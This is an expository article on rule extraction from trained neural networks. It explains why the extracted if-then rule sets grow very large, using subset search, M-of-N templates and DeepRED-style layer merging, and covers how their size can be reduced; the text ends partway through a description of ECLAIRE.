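# Why rule extraction from neural networks produces unreadably large rule sets, and how they can be reduced

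## What rule extraction produces and how its size is measured

Rule extraction converts a trained neural network into if-then rules that are meant for a person to read and check. A network may predict very well, but it stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a diagnosis or a loan decision from that list. In practice, extraction often produces hundreds or thousands of rules, which are not much easier to understand than the network itself.

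### The networks

Most work on rule extraction concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers pass in one direction, from input to output. A network that screens loan applications might have one input unit each for the applicant's income, debts and years in the current job. The input units feed one or more successive layers of hidden units (or neurons), and the last of these feeds the output units, say one for "approve" and one for "refuse". Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Each hidden or output unit sums its weighted inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through an activation function, which in many networks squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit with the highest value gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples.

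Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained why trained networks are hard to read. Even the networks of his day had hundreds or thousands of weights. Hidden units also combine features, so the effect of income may depend on debt, and a network often spreads a single concept over many hidden units, each of which also helps represent several other concepts. Craven defined the task of rule extraction as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Doctors who rely on a diagnostic system want to know how it arrives at its output, and scientists may discover a new relationship by reading the extracted model.

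Extracting rules from a network can be better than training a readable model in the first place because on some problems the network predicts better. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, compared networks with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on four real data sets. The networks were more accurate on all four. On heart disease, they classified 84.5% of unseen cases correctly, against 71.0% for the trees.

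Rule extraction predates the current interest in explaining AI. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found the first method in 1988, many more in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks that recognise functional sites in DNA. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, supplied the classification that most later surveys follow. Methods for deep networks, which have many hidden layers, came late, and Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, listed only one. New methods still appear every few months. One of the latest, *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), avoids approximation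 where possible by using a design in which the trained network is itself a logical formula, provided every neuron meets a certain condition.

### Rules and their forms

Here is an invented rule for the loan network:

IF income ≥ $40,000 AND debt < $10,000 AND years in job ≥ 2 THEN approve

The part between IF and THEN is the antecedent. This one has three conditions, and the rule applies to an applicant only when all three hold. The part after THEN is the rule's output. A rule set is all the rules from one network, together with a way to choose an output when several rules with different outputs apply or when none applies. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) resolves conflicts between rules by voting. Each rule that applies adds a coefficient to the total for its output, and the output with the highest total wins. When no other rule applies, a default rule gives the most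 common output.

The loan rule tests one variable at a time. Such rules are called propositional, and if the inputs are numbers, each rule covers a box in the input space with sides parallel to the axes. An oblique rule instead tests a weighted sum, for example IF income − 2 × debt > $25,000 THEN approve, so its boundary can be slanted. An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. "At least 2 of {A, B, C}" is shorthand for three ordinary rules, which test A and B, A and C, and B and C.

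The choice of form changes the count, as a small example of Craven's makes clear. He took a single neuron with five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum is greater than 9. Three propositional rules describe it exactly:

- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN 1
- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN 1
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN 1

None of the three rules can lose a condition without becoming wrong. In the second, x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, so the sum is already 10, and x3 and x4 cannot lower it. Without the condition on x5, the sum could fall to 6 and the rule would be wrong. A single rule with an M-of-N condition can replace all three: IF x1 AND at least 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5} THEN 1. A single oblique rule can also replace them: IF 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 > 9 THEN 1. But this rule merely copies the neuron's weights, so it doesn't help a reader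 who could not make sense of the neuron.

### Three families of extraction

Decompositional methods use a network's weights or its activations (the values that the hidden units take on actual inputs) to produce rules for individual hidden and output units. They then chain or merge these rules so that they run from the inputs to the final output. Towell and Shavlik's method uses the weights. In their example, a unit Z has seven inputs. Three of them, A, C and F, have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. Z switches on when the weights of its active inputs sum to more than 10.9. The method first groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average. One heavy input plus all four light ones comes to only 10.5, while any two heavy inputs come to 12.2. The light inputs therefore never matter, and the unit becomes IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN Z. This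 depends on units that are nearly always fully on or fully off, and on weights that fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik could rely on both conditions because they had built their networks from expert rules, but ordinary networks seldom meet them.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, work from activations. Their system fits a decision tree to the values in the last hidden layer, which yields rules like "IF this hidden unit is at or below −0.37 THEN class 0". It then treats that condition as a thing to explain in terms of the layer below, and carries on down to the inputs. The finished program keeps the hidden units as intermediate terms. Trieu and Son note that its size grows in proportion to the network's and that people may find it hard to inspect by eye. (Other ways of joining the layers can do far worse.)

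Pedagogical methods ignore the network's internal structure. They take a collection of inputs with the network's output for each and produce rules that link inputs to outputs directly. The classic example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which grows a decision tree, a flowchart of tests in which each path from the top to an end point amounts to one rule. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances to choose each test, and when there were too few in the training data, it generated new ones and ran the network on them. Kodavanti and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the candidate rule sets that best match the network. Their method works even without the original training data, using random inputs drawn from each feature's range.

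Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. They examine hidden units, but their rules relate inputs directly to outputs. In an example Hailesilassie gives, Hruschka and Ebecken cluster the activations of the hidden units and then look for rules that relate the inputs to the clusters. The categories are not sharply separated. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, starts from one input and its output, then widens the permitted range of each variable as long as he can prove that the output stays the same. Hailesilassie classifies this method as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic. Eclectic seems the better label, since the proof requires the network's weights.

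### Fidelity, accuracy and coverage

There are three common scores for how well a rule set does its job. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct label, whatever the network does. Coverage is the share to which at least one rule applies, leaving the default rule aside. Suppose that a rule set for the loan network has two rules, A and B, plus a default of "refuse", and that ten past applicants serve as the test:

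| Applicant | Rule that applies | Rules' output | Network's output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | A | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | A | approve | approve | refuse |
| 4 | A | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | B | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | B | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | B | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 8 | B | refuse | approve | refuse |
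| 9 | none | refuse (default) | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | none | refuse (default) | approve | approve |

Rule A or rule B applies to eight of the ten applicants, so coverage is 80%. The rules match the network on every applicant except 4, 8 and 10, so fidelity is 70%. They match the correct label on applicants 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, so accuracy is 60%. On applicants 3 and 7 the rules reproduce the network's mistakes, which raises fidelity but lowers accuracy. Someone auditing the network needs the rules to reproduce those mistakes. On applicant 8 the rules are right and the network is wrong, so the rules fail to describe what the network does.

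Published scores need careful reading because papers calculate and name them differently. Without the default rule, fidelity drops to 60% if the two uncovered applicants count as failures, and rises to 75% if they are left out. Kodavanti and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the network, which is fidelity as defined here. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean the accuracy of the rules as a percentage of the network's accuracy. The network above is right on seven applicants and the rules on six, so by that definition fidelity would be 86%, although the two disagree on three applicants in ten. A rule set could even score 100% this way while being wrong about entirely different applicants than the network.

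### Measures of size

Rule extraction is meant to produce comprehensible rule sets, meaning ones that a person can use or understand, but researchers seldom measure comprehensibility itself. Instead, they usually report the number of rules, the average number of conditions per rule, and the total number of conditions. Craven's neuron in propositional form has three rules, three conditions per rule, and nine conditions in total.

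Nobody hides that these are substitutes. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted the parts of their trees. Kodavanti and colleagues describe their total of conditions as a "proxy for explainability". The trouble is that the proxies can disagree with each other. On a data set of protein-coding DNA, Craven and Shavlik's comparison included ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with M-of-N tests. Its trees had 66 tests on average against 155 for C4.5, which makes them look much the simpler. Count every condition inside those tests, though, and ID2-of-3 comes to 455 against 155. (TREPAN beat both, with 10 tests and 36 conditions.)

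Counts also give every condition the same weight, however hard it is to understand. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extracted rules from a network that sorts scientific papers by topic using their words and citation links. Across their benchmark data sets, they got up to 83.8% fewer rules than LogicXGNN, an earlier method, and up to 30.2% higher fidelity. But a typical condition in their rules is that a given word belongs to the minimal explanation of a paper's classification, by way of another paper two links away. This counts as one condition, just as "debt < $10,000" does. It would take experiments with readers to show whether people find the smaller of two rule sets easier to use.

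### Forced and avoidable size

Thrun trained a network with only five hidden units to predict where the tip of a jointed robot arm would end up, and extracted rules to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the input space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun writes that about 11 rules cover half the space, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in his table, but coverage clearly grows slowly after that.) Ten thousand rules are too many for anyone to check the network by reading them, and they still leave out nearly a sixth of the possible positions. Thrun doubted that methods for turning arbitrary networks into accurate, compact rule sets would ever exist.

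A rule set can be large for two reasons. Part of the size is forced, meaning that any exact description in the chosen rule form needs at least that many rules. Thrun's rules are boxes, but the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and no finite number of boxes fills a curved region exactly, whatever algorithm is used. Craven's neuron also has a forced size, which is three rules in propositional form, or one if the form allows M-of-N conditions.

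The rest is avoidable and consists of redundant rules and conditions that the extraction algorithm adds. An algorithm that listed every combination of inputs that switches Craven's neuron on would return eight rules with five conditions each. Its fidelity would be 100%, but it would use 40 conditions where nine would be enough. Real algorithms have milder forms of this problem. Thrun's proofs are conservative and sometimes reject a valid wider rule, so further rules are needed to cover the same inputs. Craven observed that methods working unit by unit tend to return more rules for a larger network even when the function it computes is no more complicated. El Mekkaoui and colleagues warn of "an excessive number of redundant or irrelevant rules", above all from decompositional methods and large networks, and complain that the literature pays too little attention to removing them.

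The avoidable part of a rule set's size can be cut without losing fidelity. Getting below the forced size requires changing the rule form, changing the network, or accepting rules that sometimes disagree with the network. Craven and Shavlik accepted some disagreement when they capped TREPAN's trees at 15 tests, and fidelity was between 85.7% and 95.9% on their four data sets. For a large rule set from a real network, it's usually unclear how much of the size is avoidable. Thrun, for example, did not work out how many of his 10,000 rules a better algorithm could have eliminated.

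## How a single neuron can need thousands of rules

Suppose every input to a neuron is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and the neuron is either on or off. The neuron is then a threshold test that switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a fixed number, the threshold. For a neuron with 21 inputs, the 21 weights and the threshold describe the test completely. Writing the same test as ordinary propositional rules can take anywhere from one rule to 352,716, depending on the weights.

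### Subset search

Early decompositional methods turned a neuron into rules by trying combinations of inputs. Towell and Shavlik call this approach SUBSET and cite versions by Saito and Nakano in 1988 and Fu in 1991. It searches for every minimal set of active inputs that guarantees the neuron passes its threshold, whatever the values of the other inputs, and writes one rule for each set.

Take a neuron with inputs A, B, C and D, weights 5, 3, 3 and 2, and a threshold of 7.

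1. Deal with negative weights. An input with weight −4 has the same effect as its opposite with weight +4, provided the threshold also rises by 4. After this swap all weights are positive. (This neuron has no negative weights, so nothing changes.)
2. Try single inputs. The heaviest has weight 5, so none is enough.
3. Try pairs. A and B add up to 8, and so do A and C, which gives two rules. A and D reach exactly 7, which isn't more than 7, and the other pairs fall further short.
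4. Try triples, but skip any that contain a successful pair, since the third condition would be redundant. That leaves only B, C and D, which add up to 8 and give another rule.
5. Stop, because the set of all four inputs contains sets that already work.

The result is three rules:

- IF A AND B THEN 1
- IF A AND C THEN 1
- IF B AND C AND D THEN 1

The rules match the neuron exactly. An input that a rule leaves out can only raise the total, so no rule applies when the neuron is off. Whenever the neuron is on, its active inputs include at least one of the three sets.

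The search itself quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A neuron with 50 inputs has about 10^15 subsets, and Towell and Shavlik considered the full search impossible to run on their networks. Practical versions used shortcuts that lost some accuracy, and they tended to return repetitive rules that were hard to interpret. Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger later organised the search for a single neuron as a tree and skipped whole branches of it, with good average running times. However, a faster search does not shorten the resulting list of rules.

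### Equal weights

A neuron with five inputs (A to E), each with weight 1, and a threshold of 2.5 switches on when at least three inputs are active. Subset search therefore returns all ten possible triples: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE.

In general, "at least M of N" becomes N!/(M!(N−M)!) ordinary rules with M conditions each. The count grows quickly for neurons that take a majority vote of their inputs:

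| Inputs | Active inputs required | Ordinary rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | at least 5 | 126 | 5 |
| 13 | at least 7 | 1,716 | 7 |
| 17 | at least 9 | 24,310 | 9 |
| 21 | at least 11 | 352,716 | 11 |

The list for 21 inputs contains almost 3.9 million conditions, and reading it at ten seconds per rule would take 980 hours. No other neuron with 21 inputs can need more rules, because none of its minimal sets contains another, and a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 limits such a collection to 352,716 sets.

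The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to the number of rules, though. If one of the 21 inputs has a weight of 10, the other twenty have weights of 0.4 each, and the threshold is 9, then the neuron needs only one rule with one condition. The heavy input is always enough to switch it on, since the twenty light inputs together reach only 8. The threshold matters too. With 21 equal weights, a threshold that requires at least one active input gives 21 rules with one condition each, while a threshold that requires all 21 gives a single rule with 21 conditions.

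### Why no simplifier can shorten the list

The ten rules for "at least 3 of 5" look repetitive, but no program could merge any of them without introducing errors. Suppose one rule covered both the input where only A, B and C are on and the input where only A, B and D are on. It could contain only conditions that hold for both inputs, namely that A is on, B is on and E is off. But then it would also apply when only A and B are on, and the neuron is off for that input, so the rule would be wrong.

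The same goes for any two of the ten inputs with exactly three active features. They have at most two active features in common, and a rule that covers both also covers the input where only those common features are active. Since no two of the ten can share a rule, they need ten rules. In the 21-feature case, 352,716 inputs have exactly 11 active features, and again no two can share a rule.

Hellerstein and Kletenik (2011) study the general form of this argument in *On the Gap Between ess(f) and cnf_size(f)*. They call two input patterns independent if no correct rule covers both. A rule set therefore needs at least as many rules as there are patterns in the largest collection in which every pair is independent, a bound they credit to Čepek and colleagues. For monotone functions, where activating another input never turns the output off, the bound equals the minimum number of rules. A neuron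 is monotone once its negatively weighted inputs are replaced by their opposites.

*Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) credits Quine (1954) with an even stronger result for such functions. The smallest list of rules is unique, and it consists of every correct rule that would become wrong if any condition were removed. A complete subset search finds exactly these rules, so for a single neuron it produces the smallest possible list.

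Describing when the neuron is off, and making "on" the default, doesn't reduce the number of rules for the majority vote. The neuron is off when at least 11 of the 21 inputs are inactive, which again takes 352,716 rules. Covering even half of the 1,048,576 combinations of inputs that switch the neuron on takes at least 512 rules, because every correct rule has to name at least 11 active inputs and so covers at most 1,024 combinations.

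A more promising way to reduce the number of rules is to rely on the fact that real data never contain every combination of inputs. If a bank has records of 5,000 applicants, 5,000 rules are always enough to match the neuron on those records, and far fewer may do. Some combinations are also impossible, such as being both under 30 and over 60. The minimum number of rules is smaller when they only have to be right about inputs that can occur, but then someone has to know which inputs can occur.

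### Parity

Parity needs more rules than any single neuron does. Its output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are active, so changing any one input always changes the output. A rule that left out an input would be wrong for half the combinations it covered. With ten inputs, each rule therefore needs all ten conditions and covers exactly one combination. An odd number of inputs are active in 512 combinations, so parity needs 512 rules with 5,120 conditions in total. According to Hellerstein and Kletenik, a function of n yes/no inputs never needs more than 2^(n−1) rules, which is 512 for ten inputs. A single neuron with ten inputs needs at most 252.

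One neuron cannot compute parity, because adding active inputs would have to turn it on, then off, then on again. A small network with ten hidden units can. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds them up with alternating weights of +1 and −1, so three active inputs give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four give 0. The network has a simple, regular structure, but its ordinary rules look like a table of random cases.

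### The MofN algorithm

The rule set becomes much smaller if a rule can specify how many of its conditions must be true. For example, "at least 11 of these 21 conditions are true" is a single M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik adopted this form after noticing that the lists from subset search often contained such patterns, spread over many separate rules. M-of-N rules can also express an ordinary AND (M = N) or OR (M = 1).

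Their algorithm, MofN, produced the rule "at least 2 of {A, C, F}" for the seven-input unit described earlier. It has six steps:

1. For each hidden and output unit, group links with similar weights. Towell and Shavlik stopped merging groups when no two were closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit switches on. Sometimes arithmetic settles this, as it does for the four light links in their example. More often the algorithm goes through the training examples and drops a group if the network classifies every example correctly without it.
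4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, so that the altered units still behave as on/off switches.
5. Write each unit as a rule that multiplies the number of true conditions in each group by the group's weight and compares the total with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the arithmetic with a plain "at least M of N".

The grouping in the first two steps makes inputs interchangeable, so an M-of-N rule can summarise them. The rule can also start to differ from the network at this point, because the original weights were only roughly equal.

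Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two tasks from molecular biology: recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that mark where a gene's transcription starts) and splice junctions. They built networks from expert rules that were right on only 50% and 61% of examples, then trained them. They tested the extracted rules on DNA sequences held out from training, repeating a tenfold split of the data eleven times. On both tasks the MofN rules did at least as well as the networks, while rules from a heuristic subset search did significantly worse. Towell and Shavlik suspected that simplification had removed some overfitting, meaning detail learned from the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The MofN rules' advantage over the networks had been larger in earlier tests, but it was no longer statistically significant after they improved the networks' training.

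A promoter network with about 3,000 links became only nine rules. But step 6 did not succeed on every rule, and four are still weighted sums. One of these has seven groups of conditions on the DNA sequence. To apply it, a reader counts the matches in each group, multiplies the counts by 5.0, 3.1, 1.9, 1.5, −1.5, −1.9 and −3.1, adds the results, and checks whether the total is greater than −10. Towell and Shavlik admit that their table of rules is "somewhat murky", though it's obviously better than 3,000 links.

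### Templates for M-of-N rules

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994), Alexander and Mozer objected that such weighted rules may be too detailed and hard to reason about. They also pointed out that MofN takes a lot of computation and needs the training examples. Their method uses only the weights. It compares each neuron with idealised neurons, called templates, that compute M-of-N rules exactly, and picks the nearest template.

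With inputs coded as −1 and +1, the template for "at least M of N" has a weight of p for each listed condition (−p if it is negated), a weight of 0 for every other input, and a bias of (1 + N − 2M)p. The total is +p when exactly M conditions hold and −p when one fewer holds, so the template switches on at M conditions.

Suppose a neuron has weights 5.1, 4.9, −5.0, 5.2 and 0.2 for inputs A to E, and a bias of 4.8. To test "at least 2 of 4", the method takes the four largest weights, ignoring sign. The template gives these weights a common size p and has a bias of (1 + 4 − 4)p, or p. The best-fitting p is the average of the four weights' sizes and the bias, which is 5.0. The template's weights are then 5, 5, −5, 5 and 0, with a bias of 5, and its squared distance from the real neuron is only 0.1% of the neuron's squared length. The resulting rule, IF at least 2 of {A, B, NOT C, D} THEN 1, agrees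 with the neuron on all 32 possible inputs.

Trying every possible rule this way would be impractical for a larger neuron, because there are 393,660 M-of-N rules on 10 inputs and over 46 billion on 20. But for given values of M and N, only the template built on the N largest weights can be the nearest, and the sign of the neuron's bias rules out some values of M and N. This leaves 30 candidates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20.

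Alexander and Mozer also allow limited nesting, with an M-of-N condition inside an AND or an OR. Craven's five-input neuron from the previous section needs this, because its rule is x1 AND at least 2 of {x2, x3, NOT x5}. The nested templates raise the number of candidates to 150 for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20, which is still easy to search.

The next table gives their results on three real data sets, with an example rule from each. The tasks are to recognise promoters, to predict a US politician's party from votes in Congress, and to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours. Counting gives the number of ordinary rules that each M-of-N rule replaces.

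| Task | Example of extracted rules | Ordinary rules replaced | Network's test accuracy | Rules' test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | at least 5 of 13 | 1,287 | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Party | at least 5 of 6, or one other condition | 7 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Tumours | at least 4 of 8, and at least 3 of 6 | 70 and 20 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The promoter rule fits on one line and stands for 1,287 ordinary rules, none of which a simplifier could remove. This is a real neuron's worth of knowledge, so the explosion isn't confined to invented examples. The rule also lost 6.6 percentage points of accuracy against the network, and Alexander and Mozer note that Towell and Shavlik's more complicated rules had reached 93–96% on the same task. On the other two tasks the short rules cost almost nothing. (The 70 and 20 for tumours belong to two separate hidden units, and combining units multiplies rules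 further.)

Templates also handled MONK-2, a test problem whose answer is yes when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Ordinary rules need 15 cases with six conditions each. Alexander and Mozer's network learned one hidden unit for "at least 2" and another for "at least 3", and the extracted rules combine them as "at least 2 but not 3". These rules classified all 432 test cases correctly. The same approach reduces ten-input parity from 512 rules to five: exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

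### Numeric inputs

With numeric inputs, even a neuron with two inputs can need infinitely many ordinary rules. Suppose x and y each range from 0 to 1, and the neuron switches on when x is greater than y. These inputs form the triangle below the diagonal of a square. Each ordinary rule covers a rectangle, and no finite number of rectangles can exactly fill that triangle.

Rules that describe boxes can only approximate the region below the diagonal. If we divide the square into 50 columns of equal width and draw in each the tallest box that stays below the diagonal, each column leaves out a triangle 1/50 wide and 1/50 high, with an area of 1/5,000. The 50 triangles add up to 1/100, so the rules are wrong on 1% of the square. In general, n columns leave an error of 1/(2n), so reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 columns.

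Arranging the boxes differently doesn't help if they have to stay inside the triangle. Any such box can be extended right and down to the edges of the square and still be under the diagonal. The best arrangement is therefore a staircase, which leaves out the least of the triangle when its steps are equal. If boxes may also extend above the diagonal, so that some rules are wrong in the other direction, 25 columns are enough for a 1% error.

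The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron with three inputs switches on when z is below the average of x and y. Dividing x and y into 50 parts each, as before, gives 2,500 columns for a 1% error. A fourth input raises this to 125,000, even though these neurons have only three and four weights. A single oblique rule, IF x + y − 2z > 0 THEN 1, describes the three-input neuron exactly.

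### What richer rules cost the reader

As with Craven's neuron, an oblique rule only restates the weighted sum, which may be fine with three inputs but not with 200. Voting between rules can hide the same sum. A rule set could describe the 21-input majority vote with 42 one-condition rules, two for each input. One would vote "on" if the input is active, and the other would vote "off" if it is inactive. The reader would still have to add up the votes to know what the rule set does.

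M-of-N rules are a more reasonable compromise. Checking one against a case only takes counting, but it is harder to see what any single condition does. No condition in "at least 5 of 13" is necessary, unlike in an ordinary rule, and a given condition changes the result only when exactly four of the other twelve hold. Explaining a negative answer is also awkward. If a DNA strand meets three of the 13 conditions, there are 45 pairs of further conditions that would make the rule apply. Alexander and Mozer call M-of-N expressions "quite amenable to human comprehension", which seems plausible for a list of six votes, but they did not test this on readers.

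The form also treats all its conditions as equally important. Little is lost if the weights fall into groups of similar values. Otherwise, one must either round the weights, which makes the rule less faithful to the network, or keep them, which means the reader has to do arithmetic to apply the rule.

### Finding the smallest rule set

The smallest set of ordinary rules for one neuron may be enormous, but it is clear what the set contains. For a whole network, even finding the smallest set is hard. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) reports a result Golea published in 1996, that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network and extracting them directly from data are both NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. Training a rule learner on the data instead of the network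 therefore does not avoid the difficulty.

A short argument shows why the smallest rule set in particular is so hard to find. Take a logic puzzle made of many clauses, such as "A or NOT B or C", all of which must be true at once. Build a network with one hidden unit for each clause, and an output unit that switches on only if every hidden unit is on. If the puzzle has no solution, the network never switches on, and the smallest set of rules for "on" is empty. A program that could always find the smallest rule set quickly could therefore also decide quickly whether any such puzzle has a solution, and that is the classic NP-hard problem. (Merely checking that a given rule set holds for a network raises complexity questions of its own, which Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines.)

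Getting close to the minimum is also hard. Hellerstein and Kletenik cite a theorem by Umans about shortening an existing logical formula, which is the task that remains after extraction returns a long rule set. Even finding a version within a certain factor of the shortest length, where the factor grows with the number of inputs, belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe are harder than NP-complete ones.

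Counting independent inputs doesn't reliably give the minimum number of rules either when the function isn't monotone. Hellerstein and Kletenik start from a case in which any two of a group of inputs can share a rule but no three can. With 20 such inputs, no two are independent, so the count gives a lower bound of one rule, but the minimum is ten. They also construct functions for which this gap grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A rule set with thousands more rules than the bound may therefore be highly redundant or have no redundancy at all.

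## How rules multiply from layer to layer

When a decompositional method joins the rules for a deep network's layers in the most direct way, the number of rules multiplies at each layer, and many of the resulting rules can be redundant. In one experiment, a method called DeepRED returned 9,150 rules on average for networks that two simple rules would have described more faithfully.

### DeepRED and REM-D

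Most extraction methods suit shallow networks, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues found in their review. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, extended one of these methods, CRED, to networks of any depth. Zilke and two colleagues published the extended version, DeepRED, in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every hidden unit.
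2. For one output class, use C4.5 to fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Its paths become rules such as IF h1 > 0.6 AND h2 ≤ 0.3 THEN approve.
3. Explain each condition, such as h1 > 0.6, with a new tree over the layer before, and carry on down to the inputs, as Trieu and Son later did.
4. Merge the layers, starting from the output. Replace each condition with the rules that explain it, until only inputs are left.
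5. After each merge, delete rules that contradict themselves and conditions that add nothing.

Shams, Dimanov and colleagues made the procedure more efficient in *REM* (2021). Their version, REM-D, uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, and merges each layer's rules as soon as they are available. It cleans up after each merge, so it has fewer conditions to explain at the next layer down.

### Why the replacements multiply

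Take the rule IF h1 > 0.6 AND h2 ≤ 0.3 THEN approve, and suppose the trees for its two conditions give these rules:

- IF income ≥ $40,000 AND debt < $10,000 THEN h1 > 0.6
- IF income ≥ $80,000 THEN h1 > 0.6
- IF years in job ≥ 2 THEN h2 ≤ 0.3
- IF debt < $5,000 THEN h2 ≤ 0.3

An applicant can satisfy the condition on h1 in two ways and the condition on h2 in two ways, and any pairing leads to approval. An ordinary antecedent can join conditions only with AND, so each pairing needs a rule of its own:

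1. IF income ≥ $40,000 AND debt < $10,000 AND years in job ≥ 2 THEN approve
2. IF income ≥ $40,000 AND debt < $5,000 THEN approve
3. IF income ≥ $80,000 AND years in job ≥ 2 THEN approve
4. IF income ≥ $80,000 AND debt < $5,000 THEN approve

The clean-up has already shortened rule 2 by removing the condition "debt < $10,000". But all of rule 4 is redundant, since everyone who meets it also meets rule 2. DeepRED and REM-D would both keep rule 4, because they remove redundant conditions within a rule but don't check for redundant rules.

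The number of rules grows quickly with each merge. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the trees replace them with 4, 5 and 6 rules. Merging gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 rules. If each replacement has two conditions, each of the 120 rules has six. If the next layer down has two replacements for each condition, every rule becomes 2^6 = 64 rules, which makes 7,680 in total. If those replacements also have two conditions each, every rule now has 12 conditions, and a third merge with two replacements per condition multiplies the total by 2^12, to more than 31 million.

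Shams and colleagues put the complexity of a merge at x × z^y, for x rules with up to y conditions each and up to z replacements per condition. Since y is the exponent, long rules increase the complexity most. Fitting the trees can also take a lot of computation. With n training examples, a single tree can contain up to n − 1 different conditions, each of which requires its own tree one layer down, so the worst case grows as n to the power of the number of hidden layers. Real runs stay well below these limits because C5.0 prunes its trees and because many combinations contradict themselves, such as one requiring a patient to be both over 65 and at most 46.

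All 120 combinations in the example are necessary if each of the 15 replacement rules tests inputs that none of the others test. Usually, though, hidden units share inputs, so the combinations overlap, as rules 2 and 4 do above.

If the rules are not merged, as in Trieu and Son's system, the example needs one rule for the output, 15 for its three conditions, and at most 60 for the 30 conditions below those. The total is at most 76 rules instead of 7,680, but the reader has to work with conditions like "h1 > 0.6", which mean nothing by themselves.

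### DeepRED's own tests

Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks with various settings, allowing each run 10 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours. Of these runs, 65 (46%) failed. In 54 cases DeepRED ran out of memory, always during merging and usually at the first merge.

The hardest case was a network with only 15 hidden units in two layers, which distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits using 784 pixels. One run used a tenth of the training images, about 1,200, and produced 275,104 rules. That is more than 200 rules per image, though one rule per image would have been enough to reproduce the network's answers on those images. Zilke could not measure the rule set's fidelity because the calculation didn't finish within the 24-hour limit.

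On the same network, another DeepRED run reached 94% fidelity with 120,426 conditions. As a baseline, Zilke ran C4.5 on the inputs and the network's outputs, without access to the hidden layers, and it reached about 94% fidelity with eight conditions. Both rule sets have the same form, so nearly all of DeepRED's conditions here were avoidable.

Yet DeepRED extracted the smallest possible rule set for parity with eight inputs, a function that needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. The rules matched the network, which Zilke had built by hand to compute parity, with perfect fidelity. DeepRED used only 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and the C4.5 baseline did no better than chance on the rest. DeepRED succeeded because the network's hidden layers compute parity by combining two values at a time, so it only needs examples of the four combinations of each pair,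 not every combination of all eight inputs.

On an artificial data set whose true rules compare inputs with each other, DeepRED first removed two of the five inputs, then reached 93% fidelity with four rules containing 12 conditions in total. The baseline needed 35 rules and 265 conditions to reach 92%. On a second artificial data set, which a decision tree can represent easily, the baseline was much more faithful than DeepRED.

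### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the multiplication by replacing whole antecedents instead of single conditions. Their method, ECLAIRE, treats each hidden layer separately:

1. Record the network's output for every training example.
2. For each hidden layer, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict this output directly from the layer's activations.
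3. Take the whole antecedent of one of these rules, say h1 > 0.6 AND h2 ≤ 0.3, and note for each training example whether it holds.
4. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this yes or no from the network's inputs.
5. Keep the rules that predict yes, and give them the output of the rule they replace.
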